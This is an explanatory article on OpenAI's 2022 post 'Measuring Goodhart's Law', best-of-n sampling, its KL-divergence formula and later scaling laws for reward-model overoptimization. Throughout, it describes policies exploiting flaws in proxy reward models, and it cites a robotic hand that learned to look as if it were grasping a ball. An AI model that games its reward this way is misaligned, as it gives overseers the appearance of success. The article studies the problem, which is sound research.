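# OpenAI's "Measuring Goodhart's Law" and overoptimization in best-of-n sampling

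## What the post set out to measure

*Measuring Goodhart's Law*, a short technical post that Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao of OpenAI published in April 2022, lays out the mathematics for tracking a common problem in machine learning. What engineers want to optimize is often hard to measure, so they optimize something easier to measure, and past some point the substitute score keeps rising while the real one falls. That October, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) applied the same tools to a large set of experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and fitted curves to the results.

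One question from those experiments, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows the problem on a small scale. A language model wrote many answers, and a reward model (a model that scores answers) with 12 million parameters rated each one. The researchers kept the answer with the highest rating. A much larger reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for human judgment and gave a second score.

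| Answers drawn (n) | Answer kept | Proxy score (small model) | Gold score (large model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
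| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten answers, the top-rated one was about the sponge. With a hundred, it was about a tornado, and it had a higher proxy score than the sponge answer but a much lower gold score. The proxy score never drops as n grows, because adding answers to a pool cannot lower the pool's maximum. The gold score can drop, and here it rises again by n = 30,000. A single question therefore doesn't show a clean rise and fall, which Gao and colleagues note appears only in averages over many questions.

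The last row is also odd because the gold model scored the pothole slightly higher than the sponge, which most people would call the right answer. The gold model is itself only a stand-in for what people want.

### Goodhart's law

The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks began to guide policy by monetary targets. Each bank tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had moved most steadily with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a pattern in past data tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". In a later account, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on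 limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Hilton and Gao quote a later, more general wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased it this way in 1997, following a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin.

Goodhart explained the economic cases mostly by incentives. People under a target adjust their behavior to meet it, and the authorities who set the target have reasons to let them. The tornado example involved no such incentives. The language model was the same at n = 100 as at n = 10, and picking the top scorer from a larger pool was enough. This makes the setting convenient to study. Goodhart's law also gives no scale for how much pressure someone has applied to a measure, or for how much worse the outcome has become. The post tries to provide both scales.

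### Reward models as proxies

Hilton and Gao take their examples from OpenAI's work on aligning language models such as GPT-3 with what people intend. OpenAI would like to optimize for goals such as how helpful a response is or how factually accurate a claim is, but judging either requires a person to check carefully. Hilton and Gao call such a goal the true objective, and they call the easier measure used in its place the proxy objective. In their work, the proxy is usually a reward model.

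The recipe appears in an OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts, which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, described in detail. Human labelers saw a post with two summaries and picked the better one. The researchers then took a language model, added an output that produces a single number, and trained it to predict the labelers' choices. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for summary $y$ of post $x$, training minimizes

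$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores is thus the model's estimate of the log odds that a labeler would prefer one summary to the other. A difference of zero means even odds, a difference of 1 means about 73 percent, and a difference of 2 about 88 percent. Only differences carry meaning, so researchers are free to choose where zero lies.

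Once trained, the reward model can score millions of answers that no person will ever read. But it learned from a limited set of comparisons, and its errors are systematic. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then checked how often the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, their larger reward model scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time, while human evaluators preferred it about 76 percent of the time. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is seeking advice, their smaller model usually gave a summary a higher score if "What should I do?" was added to the end.

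A reward model with faults like these can still match people's preferences on most ordinary pairs of answers. The faults become a problem when someone searches through many answers for the highest score. The search finds both good answers and answers whose high scores come from a fault, and no one can tell them apart by score alone.

### Best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning and KL divergence

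The search in the sponge example is best-of-n sampling, also known as rejection sampling or reranking. The original language model is called the reference policy, where a policy is a model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. For a prompt $x$, best-of-n sampling draws $n$ independent answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score $r(x, y_k)$. With $n = 1$, this is just the reference policy. The method requires no training and uses only the ranking of the answers, so rescaling the proxy doesn't change the result if the order stays the same. Each answer kept requires generating and scoring $n$ answers, so computation increases with $n$.

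Hilton and Gao point out that best-of-n sampling, though simple, can compete with more advanced methods, and cite WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answers questions by browsing the web. The method has stayed in use since. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists applications including the training of Meta's Llama 2, which was fine-tuned further on best-of-n answers, and research that trains a model to imitate its own best-of-n output so that it doesn't have to generate extra samples for each response.

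The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. This repeats over many steps, and the reward often includes a penalty for moving too far from the reference policy.

A count of samples and a count of training steps do not compare directly. Hilton and Gao therefore measure the amount of optimization by how far the distribution over answers has moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P$ is the reference distribution and $P'$ the distribution after optimization, then

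$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P' \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P'}\left[\ln \frac{P'(x)}{P(x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of how many times more probable an answer is after optimization than before, taken over many answers drawn from the optimized distribution. It is zero if the distribution has not changed and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

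The post illustrates this with a simple kind of selection. Suppose someone draws answers from $P$ until one falls in a chosen subset, and keeps that one. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the subset's probability under $P$. For example, if the subset is the top eighth of answers by proxy score, answers outside it become impossible and those inside become eight times as probable as before. The ratio in the formula is 8 for every answer that can still occur, so the divergence is ln 8, or about 2.08 nats. Keeping the top half gives 0.69 nats, and each further halving adds another 0.69, so keeping the top thousandth gives about 6.9. Best-of-n is close to keeping the top 1/n of the distribution, though its exact divergence is a little smaller.

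This distance also matters in practice. Beirami and colleagues explain that developers want a small divergence because it implies that the optimized model has largely kept the original's abilities.

The other quantity is the average of the true objective under $P'$, written $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P'}[R_{\text{true}}(x)]$. Plotting it against the KL divergence shows how the true objective changes as optimization of the proxy increases.

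### What the post claims and what it leaves out

The central claim is that, for best-of-n sampling, one can estimate both quantities efficiently from samples of the reference policy alone. Hilton and Gao conclude that the method is well suited to empirical studies of Goodhart's law. They say its main limitation is that the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so best-of-n can apply only a small amount of optimization. More optimization requires a method such as reinforcement learning.

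Hilton and Gao also assume access to the true objective. In practice this means having people, or a stand-in for them, score the answers the proxy selected. They acknowledge that even human preferences can fail to capture what we care about, but set that issue aside.

The mismatch between labels and human intent is a large thing to set aside. Labelers can reward the appearance of success: Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. In a more ordinary case, Stiennon and colleagues report that an earlier project produced summaries that its labelers rated highly but its researchers thought were fairly poor. They trained and monitored their own labelers closely to avoid a repeat, and even then the researchers agreed with one another on only about 73 percent of comparisons. In a forum version of the later paper, *Scaling laws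 for reward model overoptimization*, Gao and his coauthors wrote that this mismatch plausibly contains most of the difficulty of "outer alignment", the problem of giving an AI system an objective that matches what people want. The curves in the post and the later paper concern the gap between a proxy and the judgments it imitates, which is probably the easier part of the problem.

### An earlier experiment with summaries

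Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had used best-of-n in this way before Hilton and Gao. In an appendix to their 2020 paper, they tested how well different automatic measures hold up under optimization. They sampled summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human-written examples, selected the best of up to 2,048 according to each measure, and had people judge the results.

One of the measures was ROUGE, a standard metric that counts overlapping words and phrases between a summary and a human-written reference. The other three were the project's two main reward models and an earlier version trained on about three-quarters as much data. Selecting by ROUGE improved the summaries for a while, but quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models, and then seemed to decline much faster. The selection method was the same in every case, so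 the difference came from the proxy, and how far one can safely optimize depends on which proxy is used.

In a separate experiment, the team used reinforcement learning to train several policies against an earlier reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model. Labelers liked the summaries better after light optimization, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

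The appendix also compares best-of-n with reinforcement learning. At a given average reward, labelers judged the two methods' summaries to be of similar quality, although the paper does not show the data for this. The policy from reinforcement learning had moved further from the starting model in KL divergence. The project's final policies give a rough sense of the distances, though the team did not match them for reward. Reinforcement learning had moved them 14 and 18 nats from their starting points, while selecting the best of 512 samples amounts to 5.2 nats.

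## How the post measures optimization and its effect

Hilton and Gao use one batch of samples to estimate the average true score of the answers that best-of-n keeps, and they calculate the KL divergence with a formula that depends only on n.

### Estimating the true score from one batch

The obvious way to estimate the average true score at n = 64 is to run best-of-64 many times and average the winners' true scores, but this wastes most of the answers. A batch of 640 answers yields only ten winners, and the other 630 are discarded. The winners also can't be used to estimate the average true score at n = 32 or n = 16.

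A better method is to draw N answers once, with N at least as large as n, and treat every possible subset of n answers as a best-of-n run that could have happened. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, give the derivation in an appendix. Sort the N answers by proxy score, so that rank 1 is the lowest and rank N the highest. The answer of rank k wins a subset when the subset contains it and the other n − 1 members all rank below it. There are k − 1 answers below it to choose from, so it wins $\binom{k-1}{n-1}$ of the $\binom{N}{n}$ subsets. The average true score over all the winners is then

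$$\hat{R}_n = \sum_{k=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{k-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, R_{\text{true}}\big(y_{(k)}\big),$$

where $y_{(k)}$ is the answer of rank k. The sum starts at k = n because an answer with fewer than n − 1 others below it can never win. The weights add up to 1, since every subset has exactly one winner.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many batches. Each subset consists of n independent draws from the reference policy, so the expected true score of its winner is the quantity we want, and averaging over subsets does not change that. Because the subsets overlap, a batch holds far less information than the number of subsets might suggest, but using all of them removes the chance variation from how the batch is split into runs. Gao and colleagues adopted the estimator for their own curves because it has lower variance than repeatedly picking n answers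 at random from the pool. It also takes little compute. With 100 answers and n = 10, there are about 17 trillion subsets, but the formula needs only one sort and a sum of 91 terms.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a model gives five answers to a question, and their true scores, from the lowest proxy score to the highest, are 0, 1, 3, 4 and 2. The proxy ranks the answers correctly except that it puts the third-best answer first. The table shows the weight each answer receives.

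| n | Rank 1 (true score 0) | Rank 2 (1) | Rank 3 (3) | Rank 4 (4) | Rank 5 (2) | Estimated true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |

For n = 2, the five samples form ten pairs. The top-ranked answer wins four of them, the next wins three, and so on, which gives an estimate of (4 × 2 + 3 × 4 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 1) / 10 = 2.7. As n increases, the estimate rises and then falls, because a little selection mostly excludes the two worst answers, while more selection gives too much weight to the answer that the proxy overrates.

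A curve estimated from only five samples is unreliable. The top-ranked answer always has weight n/N, so when n is close to N, the estimate depends almost entirely on one answer. Drawing many more answers than the largest n of interest, averaging over many questions, or doing both addresses this problem. Nakano and colleagues compute the estimate separately for each question and then take the mean.

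### The formula for the KL divergence

The divergence is easier to calculate using each answer's rank instead of its text. The rank u is the share of the reference policy's answers that score lower on the proxy, so an answer with u = 0.9 beats 90 percent of them. If no two answers tie, u for a single draw from the reference policy is uniform between 0 and 1, with density 1.

The best of n draws has a rank of at most t only if all n draws do, which happens with probability $t^n$. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, $n u^{n-1}$. Since the density was 1 before selection, this is also the factor by which selection has made an answer at rank u more probable. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the answers best-of-n keeps:

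$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln u \, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step holds because the remaining integral equals −1/n. Stiennon and colleagues had already used the formula in 2020 to list the distances of their best-of-n policies.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | ln n, the cost of keeping exactly the top 1/n | Share of reference answers the winner beats, on average |
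|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.16 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 99.998% |

For large n, the divergence is almost exactly one nat below ln n, because best-of-n is less selective than sampling only from the top 1/n of the distribution. In about 37 percent of runs with large n, none of the draws lands in the top 1/n, so the selected sample ranks below it.

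The percentages in the last column follow from a short argument that Beirami and colleagues give. If we draw n + 1 answers, give n of them to best-of-n and keep one as an ordinary sample, each is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). They also compare best-of-n with sampling until an answer clears a fixed threshold, and find that best-of-n has a higher win rate for the same divergence. To match the 98.5 percent of best-of-64, for example, a threshold would have to admit only the top 3.1 percent of answers, which gives a divergence of 3.48 nats instead of 3.17. The threshold method does better when the constraint is computation.

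The derivation does not depend on what the proxy measures. If the proxy were a fixed random number assigned to each possible answer, best-of-64 would still move the distribution by 3.17 nats, but the expected change in the true score would be zero. The divergence therefore measures how selective the search was, and the estimate of the true score is needed to tell whether the selection helped.

### Where the formula overstates the distance

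The derivation treats ranks as continuous, so the post limits its formula to distributions with no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has a positive probability. A language model's answers do not meet this condition because they are finite strings of tokens, and each string has a positive probability.

Beirami and colleagues prove that for such discrete outputs the formula is only an upper bound. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which the proxy scores higher. Best-of-n returns the lower-scoring answer only if all n draws produce it, which has probability $1/2^n$. As n grows, the probability of the higher-scoring answer rises from one half toward 1, so the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At n = 4 the true divergence is 0.46, while the formula gives 0.64. At n = 64 it is 0.69, while the formula gives 3.17, and the gap grows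 without limit as n increases.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the same bound in a way that makes the cause easier to see. The proof starts with n random numbers from an exponential distribution, for which the formula is exact, and converts them into proxy scores with a function that preserves their order. By the data processing inequality, this conversion can't increase the KL divergence. If the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution, the conversion is reversible and the divergence stays the same. If the outputs are discrete, a range of numbers becomes the same answer, and differences within that range are lost. In the two-answer example, the better answer occupies the upper half of the ranks, so searching harder to move the winner from the top half to the top 64th still produces the same answer.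 Mroueh's proof also covers proxies that give different answers the same score, a case that Beirami and colleagues had excluded.

How much this matters depends on how probable the individual answers are. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer, so the formula is accurate when n²δ is far below 1. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 64 is less than 0.01 nats. The same guarantee at n = 60,000 requires that no answer be more likely than about one in a trillion. The bound is cautious, and the formula is often accurate even where the bound doesn't guarantee it. With L equally likely answers, the true divergence stays close to the formula as long as n is well below L, and levels off around n = L.

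Paragraph-length answers should usually meet this condition because any exact wording is extremely improbable, but short factual answers may not. Beirami and colleagues tried the prompt "What is the capital of France?" on Google's Gemma 9B model, using the likelihood of the answer as the score, and the formula was already a loose upper bound at around n = 20. They offer a replacement estimate that needs only the probability the reference model assigns to the selected answer. It tracked the exact divergence closely in their tests, though it can be noisy when a rare answer happens to score highest. They conjecture, without proof, that on average the estimate never falls below the true value, and tens of thousands of numerical trials are consistent with this.

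Beirami and colleagues say that Hilton and Gao left the assumption of small answer probabilities implicit. The post does state that its formula requires a distribution without point masses. But applying the formula to a language model also requires knowing how small the point masses must be, which Beirami and colleagues specify in their later paper.

The correction changes only the divergence axis of the plot. Repeated answers don't distort the estimate of the true score, because they are samples with equal scores. Where the formula is loose, the plotted curve puts the peak true score at a larger divergence than the policy reached. Beirami and colleagues point out that published comparisons using the formula were slightly unfair to best-of-n, because they overstated how far it had moved from the original policy.

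### The tools applied to WebGPT

The post's example is the largest version of WebGPT, which has 175 billion parameters. Nakano and colleagues first trained GPT-3 to imitate people who answered questions using a text-based web browser, with about 6,000 demonstrations. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum. This model is the reference policy. Labelers then compared pairs of answers, and a reward model trained on about 16,000 of these comparisons is the proxy.

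The true objective could be either human preference itself or a validation reward model. Human preference was slow to collect, at about ten minutes per comparison, and noisy, with two labelers agreeing only 73 percent of the time. The team trained the validation model on a separate portion of the comparisons, so it should not share the accidental errors that the proxy picked up from its own training data. But it learned from the same labelers by the same method, so it can share errors that come from either.

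The researchers fed the validation model's scores into the subset estimator and compared the prediction with real human preferences. The prediction matched them well up to n = 64. Nakano and colleagues expected it to become too high at larger n, as the search began to exploit the validation model's errors as well.

According to the post, best-of-4 already gave a significant boost in human preference, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of no more than 0.64 nats. Labelers preferred best-of-64 to the reference policy 68 percent of the time. If overoptimization had begun by then, it had not come close to undoing the gains, so the WebGPT example illustrates the measurements better than it illustrates Goodhart's law.

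The team also used reinforcement learning against the same reward model, and labelers preferred that version to the reference policy only 58 percent of the time. It had moved much further, about 12 nats per question against at most 3.17 for best-of-64. Nakano and colleagues suggest four possible reasons for the gap:

- Best-of-64 makes 64 attempts at each question and so uses far more computation when answering.
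- The web is unpredictable, and best-of-64 can visit many more sites and judge what it found with hindsight.
- The reward model's training data came mostly from the reference policy and from best-of-n, which may have made it harder for best-of-n to exploit.
- Reinforcement learning has settings that need tuning, and best-of-n does not.

The experiments do not separate these explanations. The extra attempts and extra websites have little to do with how well either method optimizes a proxy, so the ten-point gap is weak evidence about optimization itself. Combining the methods worked little better than best-of-n alone. Nakano and colleagues think this may be because both methods optimized against the same fallible reward model, and because reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, leaving best-of-n less to choose from.

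The team also used the validation model to study how best to use a fixed amount of computation, which can go toward running a larger model or drawing more answers from a smaller one. A moderate amount of best-of-n sampling was generally worthwhile. The efficient combinations the team chose were 4 answers from a 760-million-parameter model, 16 from a 13-billion-parameter model and 64 from the full-sized one.

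### How far best-of-n can go

With best-of-n, each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many answers. Hilton and Gao write that in OpenAI's work on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers per prompt to reach 10 nats.

The 10-nat figure is a rule of thumb. Stiennon and colleagues' final summarization policies had moved more than 10 nats from their starting point, and labelers still preferred their summaries to the human-written ones. The peak could still be near 10 nats, because a policy that has passed its peak can remain better than the one it started from. A better reward model would also move the peak, and OpenAI writes in the post that it hopes to reach much larger divergences by improving reward modeling and reinforcement learning.

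Ten nats of reinforcement learning are not equivalent to 10 nats of best-of-n. According to the post, best-of-n gets more out of each nat at small divergences, while reinforcement learning needs less computation at large ones. Gao and colleagues explain that a policy can change in ways that don't affect the reward, which increases the divergence without improving anything, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior substantially. They conclude that KL divergence is a sound scale within one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

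Best-of-n is impractical for large amounts of optimization, though, so reinforcement learning is usually needed. In the summarization project, reducing the penalty on divergence from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the divergence of one set of reinforcement-learning policies from 3.8 nats to 19. To reach 19 nats with best-of-n, the model would have to write almost 500 million summaries of every post.

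## The curves fitted in the scaling-law paper

In the WebGPT work, human comparisons covered best-of-n only up to n = 64, which was too small to show a clear fall in the true objective. Six months after the post, Gao and colleagues used the same estimator and KL formula up to n = 60,000, with proxies of many sizes, and ran parallel experiments with reinforcement learning. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023.

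### A model in place of the human judge

Human labels would have cost too much. Estimating a win rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 comparisons. Measuring ten points on each of ten curves would take 250,000 comparisons, or more than 40,000 hours of work at WebGPT's ten minutes per comparison. Neighboring points on a curve often differ by less than a percentage point, so even that many comparisons might not be enough.

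Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of the gold model from the sponge example as the truth. This was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The researchers used a policy to generate 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair to the same prompt, and marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, just as they would have on human choices.

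In most experiments, they then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. They used either best-of-n or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. The gold model scored the results at almost no cost, so the team could measure the true objective throughout optimization.

Because only differences between reward scores matter, the researchers set the initial policy's average score to zero for every reward model. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold score of 0.5 is an improvement of half a standard deviation.

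### The two formulas and their peaks

For small changes to a distribution, KL divergence grows with the square of the size of the change. Gao and colleagues therefore plot scores against its square root, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. After trying several formulas, they settled on one for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

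Here R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy, and α and β are positive numbers fitted separately for each method and proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola in d. Its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/2β, where the curve peaks at a height of α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's position, α/2β, as the maximum score.) The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and therefore four times its KL divergence.

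For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is β times d. The gain returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, or 7.4 times its KL divergence, so past the peak this curve falls more gradually than the best-of-n curve.

In an invented example, α is 1 for best-of-n and 0.6 for reinforcement learning, and β is 0.25 for both.

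| KL divergence (nats) | d | Answers needed for best-of-n | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 4 | 24 million | 0 | 1.01 |
| 25 | 5 | 200 billion | −1.25 | 0.99 |

Best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 147 answers per prompt. Its gain would disappear at 16 nats, which would take 24 million answers. In practice, someone using best-of-n with this proxy could overshoot the peak but would run out of computing power long before doing worse than the original policy. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, and in the example it peaks at about 16 nats and loses its gain at about 121.

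Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite. They tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which makes the slope there finite, but the new formula extrapolated much worse.

Both formulas are empirical, though later work gives some theoretical support for the best-of-n formula. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) study an idealized optimizer that multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential function of its proxy score. This yields the highest average proxy score possible at a given KL divergence. They prove that for small divergences the true score changes by approximately Ad + Bd², the same form as the best-of-n formula. The coefficient A is √2 times the covariance between the proxy and the true score, divided by the proxy's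 standard deviation. The initial slope is therefore finite, and it is steeper when the proxy tracks the true score more closely. The theorem explains why the square root of the KL divergence is a natural scale, but it does not imply that the true score must eventually fall, because B can be positive or negative.

### Testing the formulas

A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many hump-shaped curves, so predicting new data is a better test of it than fitting existing data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve to the low-divergence part of their data and checked it against the rest. This is a weaker test because they had already seen all the data when they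 chose the formula.

They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score. It rises roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line fits poorly, and the formulas they tried underestimated the score at larger divergences. A developer who can see only the proxy score therefore can't use these results to work out where the true score peaks.

As the proxy gets larger, β falls smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In best-of-n, α also changes smoothly with proxy size, while in reinforcement learning a single value of α works for every size. The researchers could use these trends to predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size.

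The position of the peak in reinforcement learning is very sensitive to β, because β appears in an exponent. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 16 nats to 55 and raises its height from 1.01 to 1.48. The same change moves the best-of-n peak only from 4 nats to 6.25. A modest error in estimating β would therefore lead to a large error in estimating when reinforcement learning should stop.

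More training data also helped, though α and β followed less regular trends. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Larger proxies did not need noticeably less data to pass this threshold, but Gao and colleagues warn that this last result contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be a quirk of the setup. Making four passes over 2,000 comparisons instead of one did not change the gold score after optimization, while making one pass over 8,000 improved it substantially.

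The experiments covered only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although one might expect a more capable policy to exploit the proxy's faults sooner.

The result for the KL penalty is more surprising, because developers use it to prevent overoptimization. In these experiments, it raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. A policy trained with the penalty followed the same gold curve as one trained without it but stopped earlier along the curve, much as if training had ended early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. PPO itself also limits how far each update moves the policy, and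 they could not explain why this limit seemed to work better than the explicit penalty.

### Why KL divergence does not compare methods

Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak and to decline afterward. Best-of-n only picks from the initial policy's answers, whereas each reinforcement learning update starts from the already changed policy. Some of the resulting movement is unrelated to the reward, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

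Choi and colleagues trained a language model on pairs of better and worse answers, then compared it with their idealized optimizer at the same very small divergence, about 0.04 nats on average. On fixed pools of candidate answers scored by a separate reward model, the trained model achieved a gain of 0.021, half the idealized optimizer's 0.042.

This is why Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by KL divergence, and it weakens one of the post's main reasons for using it. Within best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n, so a plot against n would contain the same information. The main benefit of converting n to nats was to put best-of-n and reinforcement learning on one scale. The post's figure of 60,000 answers to match 10 nats of reinforcement learning is still correct as a measure of distance, but we can't infer from it whether the two methods would exploit the proxy equally.

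The two methods look more alike when Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needs a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaks higher.

Even with a single method, a divergence that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with a form of reinforcement learning that rewards varied output. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at divergences that caused no immediate collapse in the 1-billion and 6.9-billion versions. This fits poorly with the finding that two policy sizes peaked at about the same divergence, although the training objective was different.

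### A gold model is not a human

The main objection to the 2022 experiments is that no person judged the optimized answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that results from this synthetic setting might not carry over to real ones, for instance because there is "substantial correlation between RMs" (reward models). Their proxies and gold model all used the GPT-3 architecture. If a proxy and the gold model overrate the same kind of bad answer, the gold score will not drop when the policy learns to produce it, and the measured curve will look better than the real one. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike human labels.

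*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project that simulates human labelers, shows how much the substitution can matter. Human judges gave its starting model a win rate of 44 percent. Reinforcement learning on real human feedback raised this to 55 percent, but training on simulated feedback that imitated the variability of human labelers left it at 43 percent. The simulation still ranked training methods in the same order as human feedback. Synthetic experiments may therefore be more reliable for comparing methods than for predicting how much people will like the result.

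Most later studies still use some kind of model as the judge. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that human evaluation is expensive and too slow to track a model throughout training. But the later studies vary the judge, the model family and the training method, so they test different parts of the objection.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied overoptimization without a separate reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Direct alignment methods train the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so the policy is also an implicit reward model. The team trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven strengths of the constraint on divergence. Instead of gold scores, they used the models' win rates against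 summaries from the dataset, as judged by GPT-4.

Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence increased. With the loosest constraints, models did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well. The experiment therefore supports a hump-shaped curve and the square-root scale, but it doesn't distinguish between the two formulas. *RePO* (2025) reports a good fit for another direct method even with d replaced by the average margin between preferred and rejected answers, which suggests the formula is flexible enough to fit many hump-shaped curves.

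In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under one of the three methods. This need not contradict the earlier result on policy size, because a larger policy here is also a larger implicit reward model, and larger reward models were also more resistant to overoptimization in the 2022 experiments.

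Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested language models as judges that state which of two stories is better. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which agreed with Reddit votes on 79 percent of held-out story pairs. Proxy judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With one judge that reasoned before answering, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 points and then fell to 501. Under judges of this kind, larger policies peaked earlier in training, though not necessarily at a smaller KL divergence. An 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around training step 130 and a 4-billion one around step 320.

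Gao and colleagues had also found weak evidence that proxies with equal accuracy on held-out comparisons resist optimization equally well. Raychev and colleagues found exceptions. One judge with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3 percent. Judges that answered without reasoning were less accurate than judges that reasoned, but they produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight comparisons.

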